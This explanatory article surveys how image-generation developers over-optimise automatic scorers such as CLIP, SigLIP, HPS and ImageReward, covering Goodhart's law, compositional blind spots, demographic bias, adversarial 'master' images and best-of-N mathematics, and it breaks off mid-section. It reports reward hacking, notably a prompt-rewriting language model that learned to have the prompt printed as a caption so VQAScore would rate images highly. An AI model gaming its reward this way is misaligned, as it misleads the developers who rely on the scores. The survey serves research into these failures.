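# Over-optimising CLIP, SigLIP and human-preference scores in image generation

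## What are image-text scores, and what does it mean to over-optimise one?

An image-text score is a number that a machine-learning model, called a scorer, assigns to a picture paired with a piece of text. Depending on the scorer, the number estimates how well the picture fits the text or how much people would like the picture as a response to it. Well-known scorers include CLIP, SigLIP, PickScore, HPS and ImageReward. Text-to-image generators turn a written prompt into a picture, and their developers rely on scorers because human ratings are slow and expensive. Developers compare generators by average score. They also use scores to steer a generator's output, either by keeping the best-scoring pictures or by training the generator to make more pictures that score highly.

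Those developers want a set of images that people would judge faithful to the prompt, well made and reasonably varied. The score is a proxy for that goal: it is easy to compute and usually moves with the goal. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy past the point where the goal stops improving or starts to fall. Many papers call this reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) define that term slightly more narrowly, as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy makes performance on the true objective worse. When they trained a generator on HPS, its HPS score rose while its images became over-saturated and less accurate about the objects in the prompt. Detecting this requires a gold score, a second, trusted measure that stands in for the goal and that nobody optimises, often ratings from a panel of people.

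### Matching pictures to text

Most scorers descend from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks on them together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until a picture and its own caption point in nearly the same direction, and cosine similarity measures how nearly:

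cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

At each training step CLIP takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine for every picture with every caption. N of these combinations are real pairs and the remaining N² − N, more than a billion, are mismatches. For picture i, a softmax function converts the cosines into probabilities over all the captions in the batch:

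p(caption j | picture i) = exp(t · cos(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(t · cos(i, k))

The multiplier t is learned, with a maximum of 100. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true caption. The same loss is computed for each caption across all the pictures, and training minimises the average of the two. This loss is contrastive because a true pair's cosine only has to be higher than those of the mismatched pairs. When t is 100, a cosine advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so small gaps between CLIP scores can matter.

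Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but their model learned too slowly. They switched to a "potentially easier proxy task", matching each image to its whole caption. For this, the model only has to pick up enough of the picture to tell its caption apart from 32,767 others. A picture of a bicycle with a missing pedal still matches "a red bicycle" best if no other caption in the batch mentions one, and the loss does not penalise the missing pedal.

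Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into an evaluation metric. For a caption vector c and an image vector v,

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and the values generally ran from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75. The rescaling doesn't change which of several pictures scores highest, provided their cosines are positive. The metric was designed to judge captions written for a given photograph, and it matched one set of expert ratings slightly better than the best older metric, which needed human-written reference captions. In image generation, the prompt is given and the metric is used to judge the picture, which can go wrong in ways that photographs do not.

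SigLIP keeps the two encoders and changes the loss. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues treat every picture-caption combination as its own yes-or-no question. The score for a pair is t · cos + b, where b is a learned offset, and the loss for that pair is

−log σ(z · (t · cos + b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The label z is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch. (The paper's displayed equation gives b the opposite sign, but its pseudocode and the restatement in *BiCLIP* (2026) both have +b.) Training starts with t at 10 and, since nearly all combinations are mismatches, b at −10. An unrelated pair with a cosine of zero therefore starts with a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, not far from the 1 in 32,768 combinations that are true pairs in a batch of that size.

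The sigmoid loss made training more efficient because each pair's loss doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, and it did clearly better than softmax at batch sizes below 16,000. Adding a constant to every score in a batch changes SigLIP's loss but not CLIP's, so SigLIP's training fixes the absolute level of the scores as well as their order. This hardly matters when choosing among pictures for one prompt, because t and b are the same for all of them and the picture with the highest cosine scores highest under either model. Any difference in the choice comes from the trained encoders. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that keeps the sigmoid loss and adds captioning and other objectives that improve how well the encoder represents local detail.

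### Learning from human choices

Neither loss uses human judgments of images. Wu, Sun and colleagues (*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, 2023) tested how well CLIP predicts those judgments. They collected 25,205 choices from a Discord channel where users asked a bot for several images and picked one to refine. CLIP predicted the user's pick 32.9% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing. They then trained the model further on such choices, pulling the prompt's vector towards the chosen image's and away from the others'. Its accuracy rose to 43.5%, slightly above the 42.0% of a human guesser. The retrained model's cosine similarity between prompt and image, multiplied by 100, is the first Human Preference Score (HPS).

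Later scorers mostly learn from pairs, using a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose each picture has a hidden score r for the prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers picture 1 to picture 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Two pictures with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring picture's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scorer to minimise −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over the recorded choices. This formula uses only the difference in score between two pictures for the same prompt, so the data provide no direct evidence about whether a 5 on one prompt beats a 4 on another. They provide no evidence at all about kinds of picture that annotators never saw, so the scorer has to extrapolate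 to those.

PickScore applies this formula to CLIP. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which users wrote prompts and chose between two images, with ties allowed, and fine-tuned a large CLIP model on those choices. PickScore matched the choices of held-out users 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators, 60.8% for unmodified CLIP and 56.8% for a random baseline. The annotators were at a disadvantage because they did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used the same loss on choices made by hired annotators. Their full dataset contains pictures from nine generators as well as real photographs. Their model, HPS v2, reached 83.3% accuracy on its own test set, where one annotator agreed with another 78.1% of the time.

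*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds its scorer on BLIP, a vision-language model in which the text features attend to the image features (cross-attention), and adds a small network that produces a single number. CLIP-type scorers compress picture and prompt separately and compare them only at the end. ImageReward matched human choices 65.1% of the time, about as often as two of its annotators agreed with each other. Differences in taste limit how high such percentages can go. When annotators disagree on a third of the pairs, even a scorer that predicts average taste perfectly will often be wrong about a given viewer.

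### Scorers built on vision-language models

The newest scorers replace CLIP with vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and can answer questions. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) presents VQAScore, which needs no preference data. It inserts the prompt into the question "Does this figure show …?" and uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" as the score. Because the model processes the prompt as a sentence alongside the image, it can distinguish a horse eating grass from grass eating a horse, which CLIP tends to confuse. VQAScore measures how well an image matches the text, so an ugly picture that shows the right things should score well.

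*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of model to predict preference. It adds a small network to Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, to predict a mean and a spread for each picture's score. The probability that people prefer the first picture to the second is then σ(r₁ − r₂) averaged over both distributions, so the model can make less confident predictions for pairs on which annotators are unreliable. Most of the improvement came from the larger model. On the paper's new test set, a CLIP model trained under the same conditions predicted 63.5% of choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for Qwen2-VL with the ordinary pairwise loss and 76.9% for the version with uncertainty.

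| Scorer | Starting model | What it learned from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 400 million web image-text pairs | 2.5 × cosine, floored at zero |
| SigLIP | Two encoders | Web pairs, each labelled match or mismatch | Scaled cosine plus offset |
| HPS | CLIP | 25,205 choices by Discord users | 100 × cosine |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 comparisons by app users | Scaled similarity |
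| HPS v2 | CLIP | 645,090 comparisons by hired annotators | 100 × cosine |
| ImageReward | BLIP | About 137,000 comparisons by hired annotators, less a test set | Unbounded number |
| VQAScore | Visual question-answering model | Questions and answers about images | Probability of "Yes" |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | About 1.5 million comparisons | Number with an uncertainty |

Ma and colleagues also ranked 11 generators by each scorer and compared the rankings with human ones. The rank correlation was 0.30 for CLIP, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.87 for HPS v2 and 0.94 for HPSv3. A high correlation here does not imply similar accuracy on single pictures, because ranking generators averages over thousands of pictures and errors cancel. PickScore was right on only 65.6% of single pairs from the same collection, and a scorer has to compare single pictures when it steers a generator. Every scorer in the table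 also scores one image at a time and cannot detect that a picture closely resembles the last fifty, so the proxy does not measure variety, which is part of the goal.

### Where the different pictures come from

Using a score to steer generation requires pictures that differ, and modern generators produce them through randomness. To build a diffusion model, developers add varying amounts of random noise to real images and train a network to estimate that noise, given the caption. To generate a picture, the program starts from Gaussian noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. In a flow model, the network instead estimates the velocity that carries the current array from noise towards an image, and the program follows it in small steps. In both kinds of model, the prompt narrows the range of possible pictures, but the starting noise determines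 much of the layout, pose and colour, so the same prompt with fresh noise gives a different picture. Xu and colleagues tracked ImageReward scores through 40 denoising steps for several noise seeds on one prompt. All the scores were low up to step 15, the better pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and good and bad seeds were generally distinguishable after step 30.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

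The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. An image score may remain a good guide through a lot of optimisation before it fails, so the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too blunt here. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which often occur together but produce different kinds of failure.

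Regressional Goodhart requires only that the score be inexact. The score can be written as M = G + error, where G is the goal, the picture's real merit. Among a hundred pictures of a lighthouse, the top scorer is probably good, but it probably also has some irrelevant feature, such as a patch of sky, that raises its score. If merit and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a picture that scores three points above average is, on average, only 1.5 points above average in merit. A higher score still means more merit on average, but this depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normal errors produce only a weak effect. Occasional extreme overratings are more dangerous for selection than constant small errors, because errors with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's make score and goal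 negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces images unlike those on which the score was validated. Suppose annotators preferred the more colourful of two ordinary images. A scorer that learned "more colour is better" is right within that range but wrong about a picture in lurid neon. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. The HPSv3 experiments give some idea of how scorers perform on unfamiliar images. HPS v2's accuracy fell from 83.3% on its own test set to 65.3% on Ma and colleagues' set, which includes images from newer generators and high-quality photographs. HPSv3's accuracy also fell, from 85.4%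 to 76.9%, so some of HPS v2's drop probably reflects harder pairs.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but adding it doesn't improve quality. Skilled portrait photographers often blur the background, so a scorer may learn to treat blur as a sign of quality. Training a generator to blur its backgrounds then raises the score without changing the faces. A cruder case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, would be to paint the word "lighthouse" on a wall in the picture to raise its match with the prompt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives a similar example in which a scorer learns to favour long answers because length correlates with quality. In its experiments, the causal effect would look much like the regressional one, so a plot of score against quality may not show which one is occurring.

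Adversarial Goodhart requires someone else with a different aim. For example, a seller who knows that a picture library ranks images by CLIP could add a faint pixel pattern that moves a product photograph to the top. The term "adversarial" can be confusing because machine-learning researchers call any input that fools a model an adversarial example. A generator that drifts into such patterns during training has no aim opposed to its developer's, so under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions the drift is extremal or causal Goodhart.

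### Ways of applying pressure

The extent of over-optimisation depends on how strongly a method optimises the score. Best-of-N, the gentlest common method, draws N images for one prompt from the unmodified generator (the base model) and keeps the one with the highest score. Every candidate is an image the base model would have made anyway, and the optimisation pressure grows slowly with N. Xu and colleagues used N = 64 for their illustrations.

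Guided search makes better use of the same scores by building on intermediate winners. In the method that Ma and colleagues propose, HPSv3 first chooses the best of four generators for the prompt. The program then takes the highest-scoring picture in each batch, partly covers it with noise and regenerates from there. The average HPSv3 score rose from 11.59 after one round to 12.84 after four, then levelled off. HPSv3 also chose the pictures, so the higher score alone doesn't show progress towards the goal. Noise optimisation keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise, often by following the scorer's gradient back through the denoising steps. It can arrive at noise that random drawing would almost never produce.

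Reward fine-tuning changes the generator itself, so it affects every later image. In reinforcement learning methods such as DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, the generator produces images, the scorer rates them, and an update makes images like the higher-rated ones more likely. These methods need only the scores, whereas gradient training, as in ReFL and DRaFT, also uses the scorer's internal workings to calculate how to adjust each of the generator's weights to raise the score. Xu and colleagues, who introduced ReFL, reweighted the reward loss and mixed in the generator's original training loss to prevent rapid overfitting. To limit drift in reinforcement learning, Flow-GRPO penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of images has moved from the base model's.

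The order from weak to strong is only rough. Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the scorer's gradients, but the length of training also matters. Their own reinforcement-learning run on HPS had no access to those gradients, yet its metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

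## What do these scores reward that nobody asked for?

Optimisation can raise a score by exploiting mistakes the scorer already makes, and researchers can look for many of these beforehand by testing the scorer on fixed images. Some mistakes would show up in a few dozen ordinary generator outputs. The scorer might give a higher score to a picture with swapped colours, or to the plainer of two good pictures. Other mistakes involve images so odd that a generator would almost never produce one by chance. Developers usually validate scorers on ordinary images, so they can measure the first kind of mistake in advance but get little warning of the second.

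### Which word goes with which object

CLIP is good at recognising which things a caption mentions but bad at recognising how they relate. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests this with 400 puzzles, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one puzzle, the captions describe a tree in a shopping cart and a shopping cart in a tree. A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both pictures, and the image score if it picks the right picture for both captions. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time on each. Crowd workers scored 89.5% on text and 88.5% on images, while a small CLIP model scored 30.75% and 10.5%.

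The image score is closer to what happens when a scorer steers a generator, because it compares pictures for a fixed prompt. A model can land far below chance if it gives the same picture the higher score under both captions, since it then gets one choice right and the other wrong, and fails the puzzle every time. On pairs from the same photo series, where people and background hardly change, CLIP's image score was zero. Something about the picture other than its fit to the caption was deciding the outcome, and it could decide best-of-N selection in the same way.

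In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) attributed the models' poor sensitivity to word order to the training task. They scrambled the captions in two standard image-search datasets, and most models still found the right picture almost as often. CLIP's contrastive loss trains it on much the same task of matching images to captions. A random batch of web captions seldom contains two that arrange the same words differently, so the model can reach a low loss by checking which objects are present. SigLIP's sigmoid loss uses mismatched pairs from the same kind of batch, so it offers no obvious extra incentive to learn word order.

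Yuksekgonul and colleagues' benchmark, ARO, has more than 50,000 tests. When CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and its reversal, it was right 56% of the time for spatial relations and 61% for verbs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained CLIP further, using rearranged captions as additional examples of captions that don't match the image. Its accuracy at picking the original COCO caption over four scrambled versions rose from 46% to 86%.

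That gain is hard to interpret because scrambled captions are usually bad English, so a high score doesn't show that a model used the picture. In *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026), the language model GPT-2 solved 97% to 98% of ARO's word-order tests without seeing the pictures. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) reports about 99% for models trained to write captions, compared with 33% to 46% for contrastive models of the same size. However, a captioner with its visual input set to zero also scored about 99%. CLIP's low scores still count against it, because it missed errors that can be detected from grammar alone.

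*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) removed more of the shortcuts. It contains 80 synthetic but natural-looking scenes and 1,776 edited versions of them, each with one change, such as a different colour, count or position. The edits alter 8% of pixels on average, whereas the paired images in several earlier benchmarks differ in about 97%. To pass, a model must score both correct image-caption pairs above both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible orderings satisfy this, so guessing succeeds 16.7% of the time. All 22 CLIP-style models did worse than guessing.

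| Model | CompoSET | Winoground | ColorSwap | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| CLIP B/32 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP SO400M | 13.5% | 12.2% | 37.0% | 83.6% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 13.9% | 15.2% | 39.7% | 84.3% |

ColorSwap tests colours and word order with separately made images. SugarCrepe changes only the caption, and GPT-2 does slightly worse than chance on it, so a model can't identify the correct caption by fluency alone. SigLIP 2 has therefore made real progress at rejecting wrong captions, but some of that progress depends on shared wording. Its result falls to 75.8% on SugarCrepe++, which *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes as adding a second correct caption in different words.

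In CompoSET, the models passed between 17% and 52% of the tests when the edit gave one object a new colour, but 21 of the 22 models passed fewer than 6% when it swapped the colours of two objects. They often detected that a colour was missing but not which object should have it. Delisle and Perona take the below-chance results to mean that the models score the wrong assignment higher. A model that scored one of the two pictures higher whatever the caption would fail in the same way, as happens in Winoground. Spatial and counting edits were among the hardest.

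*Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports separate scores for choosing captions and choosing pictures. On natural images, the base SigLIP 2 model chose both captions correctly in 72.8% of tests but both pictures in only 24.6%, about the rate for guessing. On controlled images that differed in quantity, it chose both pictures correctly in 10.4%. Matching crops of the image to segments of the caption raised the joint score for colour from 2.8% to as much as 95.4%, but the score for quantity only from 5.2% to 21.3%. The encoders evidently captured the colours but lost the link between colour and object when they reduced a whole scene to a single vector, while counting seems to be a deeper problem.

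Replacing CLIP with a general vision-language model helps only if the model is good enough. On 200 CompoSET tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% when asked to choose between two options, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12% and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13%. Developers can check for this fault by generating ordinary images for prompts that specify two coloured objects or a number of objects, since some will come out wrong. The fault hardly matters for a prompt such as "a lighthouse at dusk".

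### Plain pictures and rich ones

A picture can contain everything in the prompt and still score lower because it adds details the prompt didn't mention. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, International Conference on Computer Vision, 2025) used a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones, then generated pictures from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The pictures from the expanded prompts had lower average scores on CLIP (0.326 against 0.340), ImageReward (0.914 against 0.955) and BLIP's image-text matching (0.757 against 0.831). An aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt scored them higher (6.780 against 6.555). Ba and colleagues call this a scoring paradox.

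They explain it by splitting the information in an image v into a part it shares with the text t and a part the text doesn't mention:

I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

Suppose the prompt carries 10 units of information. A plain picture that shares 8 of them and adds 8 of its own scores 8 / √(10 × 16), or 0.63. A richer picture that shares 9 and adds 16 scores 9 / √(10 × 25), or 0.57, although it conveys more of the prompt. The formula is a heuristic, because a cosine between learned vectors isn't a ratio of information. But cosine depends only on direction, so any part of an image's vector that encodes unmentioned scenery still turns it away from the caption's vector.

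The paradox is mainly a problem for CLIP, BLIP and, to a lesser extent, ImageReward. HPS v2 and PickScore barely changed in the same comparison. Ba and colleagues also compared richer pictures, made by newer generators from expanded prompts, with the pictures people had preferred in the Pick-a-Pic data. CLIP scored the newer picture higher in 52.8% of pairs. The three scorers trained on human choices did so more often: ImageReward in 58.0%, HPS v2 in 71.6% and PickScore in 75.4%.

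It is also unclear which picture should have scored higher. Ba and colleagues labelled the newer pictures better because of how they were made. Their user study compared generators trained on different scorers, so it doesn't establish that people prefer the expanded-prompt pictures. Some of the drop in CLIP score may be a fair penalty for additions that no user requested. Their own scorer chose the newer picture every time, but they had trained it on labels that give such pictures the maximum score, so it may only have learned to recognise their source.

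### Who appears in the picture

Scores also vary with the apparent race and gender of the people shown. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) compared images that differed mainly in these traits, scoring every image in a set against the same prompt. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even when the prompt used a word such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked them highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. For occupations, the scorers tended to favour the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States, but they also favoured men in many jobs where women are the majority.

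A matching loss rewards a model for using any correlation that helps it pair pictures with captions, including biased ones. If most web pictures captioned "nurse" show women, a female face is useful evidence for that caption, so training raises the caption's score for pictures of women. Preference training can also introduce bias, because the Bradley-Terry loss raises scores for whatever features the winning pictures share, including those that reflect the tastes of the particular people who voted.

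These are differences between ordinary images, and a developer could find them by scoring a balanced sample. To see how optimisation affects them, Abdel Magid and colleagues ran ReNO, a gradient-based form of noise optimisation, for 100 steps per image on three fast generators. As a control, they optimised a simple measure of fine detail that uses no training data.

Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged for sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The prompts in this test asked for full-body photographs of people in everyday situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike. Exposed skin, as a share of the visible person, also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of all the scorers tested. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier work that found sexual abuse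 material in the Pick-a-Pic dataset, but they don't trace the effect to particular training images.

A second experiment used prompts that named an occupation but did not specify race or gender. Generators rarely produce a balanced mix for such prompts, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that gave, for example, a Black female doctor. They then optimised each image and classified the result by its similarity to portraits of people who had reported their own race. Averaged over the Asian, Black and Latino starting groups, 89% of images became White with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Images that started as White stayed White 99% of the time with HPS.

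The control also shifted some images towards White subjects. The same average of the published transition rates is about 20% for the control and 21% for PickScore, so PickScore shows no clear pull beyond what the procedure itself causes. HPS and ImageReward exceed the control by far too much to dismiss. Reversing the objective supports this for HPS, since 12% of Black subjects remained Black when ReNO maximised the score, compared with 74% when ReNO minimised it. However, the classifier itself uses CLIP, so it might classify a change of lighting or style as a change of race, and the result for CLIP as a reward is the least reliable.

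Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that best-of-N selection also skews which images are kept. The scores on fixed images support this, but the percentages from ReNO shouldn't be applied to best-of-N, because gradient steps can change the person in a picture, whereas best-of-N can only select from images the generator has already produced. Researchers use the term "preference mode collapse" for when a generator trained on preferences converges on a few favoured kinds of picture.

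### Words printed in the picture

CLIP also responds to writing in an image, sometimes more strongly than to the object the writing is on. In a 2021 demonstration by OpenAI researchers, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after someone stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on it. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) cites several attacks that use patches of text. The training loss does not distinguish a picture of an object from a picture of its name, and web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as a book's title or a shop's name. CLIP probably learned to read these words because doing so is an easy way to match pictures with captions.

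Newer scorers have the same weakness. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite a user's prompt in several ways so that a fixed generator would produce more varied pictures. The reward rose with variety and fell whenever a picture's VQAScore for the original prompt was below the average for ordinary samples. The training also penalised long rewrites. During training, the rewrites began to include instructions to print the original prompt as a caption inside the image. Such a caption makes it easy for the model behind VQAScore to answer "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

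At that stage the average VQAScore was 0.845, close to the 0.865 from before training, while HPSv3 had dropped from 12.34 to 11.38. After Khanuja and colleagues added a penalty for low HPSv3 scores, HPSv3 returned to 12.35. That recovery is weak evidence on its own, because HPSv3 had become part of the reward. ImageReward, which was not used in training, also rose, from 0.81 to 1.03, but stayed below its original 1.19. These averages cover all the pictures, so they don't show how much a printed caption adds to a single score.

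An ordinary sample of images would probably not show this exploit, because generators put words on posters and shop signs but seldom print the full prompt across a picture unless instructed to. A policy that writes prompts can include that instruction every time.

### Images that match almost any prompt

The most extreme images score highly for many unrelated prompts at once. Freiberger and colleagues searched for them by repeatedly changing an image x to raise its lowest cosine over a list of captions, which amounts to minimising

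L(x) = −min over k of cos(x, caption k)

For ten famous paintings, the cosine similarity between the real picture and its title was 0.27 to 0.33. A single unrecognisable pattern reached about 0.54 with all ten titles. In another test, one image optimised for 25 object categories outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in those categories. It also outscored, on average, 87% of the photographs in each of 975 categories it was not optimised for.

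Not all of these images look like noise. In one variant, Freiberger and colleagues started from a real picture and changed each pixel value by at most 15 on the 0–255 scale. The result had visible artefacts but still resembled the original, and it outscored 99.76% of the real photographs. Limiting the changes to 10 or less worked poorly. Similar images also received misleadingly high scores from BLIP and SigLIP.

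One possible explanation for the weakness is the modality gap, which means that CLIP-type models tend to place images and texts in separate regions of the vector space. Even a well-matched photograph and caption typically have a cosine of only about 0.3. The contrastive loss doesn't close the gap because a true pair only has to score higher than the mismatched pairs in its batch, and all the images in those batches come from the web. An image can therefore score far higher than any real photograph does, and the model gets no training on images in that range.

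To test whether the gap between image and text vectors explains this weakness, Freiberger and colleagues moved the two sets of vectors closer together. The image that had beaten 99.92% of photographs then beat only 3.2%. But when they searched again using the adjusted model, they found a new image that beat 63.2%. The gap therefore accounts for part of the weakness, and narrowing it makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

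Such images are very hard to find by chance. One of the searches used only CLIP's scores, as best-of-N does, and had no diffusion model to keep the candidates realistic. For the paintings, it took 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates, or more than half a million scored images, so choosing the best of 64 ordinary samples is very unlikely to find one. With access to CLIP's gradients, the search needed only 1,000 steps on a single image. Methods that follow a scorer's gradient can therefore find such images much faster, though the generator still limits which images they can reach.

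## How does a best-of-N gain curve show a score parting from its goal?

Best-of-N is the easiest form of optimisation pressure to analyse, because it only selects among images and leaves the base model unchanged. The usual tool is a gain curve, which plots how much a measure of the chosen image improves as N grows. A useful experiment needs two curves. One plots the score from the picker, the scorer that chooses among the N images. The other plots the ratings from a judge, a person or model that evaluates the chosen image but takes no part in choosing it. If the judge's curve flattens or falls while the picker's keeps rising, the score no longer tracks its goal.

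### How far best-of-N moves the images

Let u be the share of the base model's images for a prompt that score below a given image, so an image with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. If ties are impossible, all N draws land below rank u with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank. A single random draw has density 1 at every rank, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of an image at rank u by

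w(u) = N · u^(N−1)

Best-of-N selection multiplies the probability of the top-scoring image by N, and that of every other image by less. At N = 16, the median image becomes about 2,000 times less likely, and only the top 17% of images become more likely.

Best-of-N sampling can make any kind of image at most N times as common as it was in the generator's ordinary output. If a generator produces an image that exploits the score once in a million draws, best-of-128 returns such an image at most 128 times in a million. Training the generator on the score has no such built-in limit.

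KL divergence measures the whole shift by averaging the logarithm of w(u) over the images that best-of-N returns:

KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) · log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N−1)/N

With natural logarithms, the result is 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 3.86 nats at N = 128. Because the growth is logarithmic, large shifts require many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an N of around 60,000 for 10 nats.

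Many papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is in general only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As N grows, best-of-N returns the good output almost every time. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to continuous outputs and showed that equality requires a continuous score.

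Cosine scores almost never tie, so the formula suits selection by CLIP-type scores. It overstates the KL divergence when a vision-language model grades pictures from 1 to 10, because those grades often tie. If 30% of a generator's pictures get a 10, best-of-N can do no better than choose at random among them, and the KL divergence stays below log(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats, however large N is.

### Estimating the curve from one pool of images

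One way to measure a point on the curve is to draw N images, let the picker choose one, record the judge's rating and repeat. This wastes images, since 128 of them give only eight separate trials at N = 16. The appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI study of a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes a better method. It takes a pool of G outputs and averages the result over every possible subset of size N, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ subsets when G = 128 and N = 16.

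No computer has to list them. Sort the pool from the lowest picker score to the highest. The image in position i wins exactly those subsets whose other N−1 members all come from the i−1 images below it. The estimate is therefore a weighted sum of the judge's ratings:

estimate = Σ from i = N to G of [ C(i−1, N−1) / C(G, N) ] · judge(image i)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a pool of four and N = 2, there are six pairs. The best image wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one and the worst wins none, so the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many pools approaches the true best-of-N value. The same pool can be used for every N up to G.

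If the picker's own score replaces the judge's score in the formula, the sum becomes the average maximum score over all size-N subsets. Wang and Ying (2026) applied that version to image generators in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, using 128 images per prompt.

The curve is less reliable at large N than its smoothness suggests. The top-scoring image in a pool of G images has a weight of N/G, so in a pool of 128 it supplies half the estimate at N = 64 and all of it at N = 128. Neighbouring points also reuse the same images, so one atypical image can shift a long stretch of the curve. Averaging over many prompts helps with both problems.

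### A noisy score that keeps working

Suppose the score and the goal, each measured in standard deviations from its average, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 across the base model's images for a prompt. An image with score s then has an average goal value of 0.5s. The expected highest score is 1.77 among 16 images and 2.59 among 128, so the expected goal value of the chosen image is 0.88 at N = 16 and 1.30 at N = 128.

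With regressional Goodhart alone, the goal gains half as much as the score at every N and never declines. If the score is merit plus independent error, a correlation of 0.5 means that the error has three times the variance of the merit. Such a scorer orders a random pair of images correctly two-thirds of the time, close to the 65.6% that PickScore reached on the HPSv3 test set. A scorer whose accuracy seems mediocre can therefore still be useful for selecting from many images, provided its errors are of this kind.

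The score becomes more misleading about the size of the gain, because the difference between score and goal grows from 0.88 to 1.30 standard deviations. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in robot-control models, where the larger N was, the more selection favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores. A growing difference alone is not over-optimisation, since the goal may still be improving.

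### A few exploits among ordinary images

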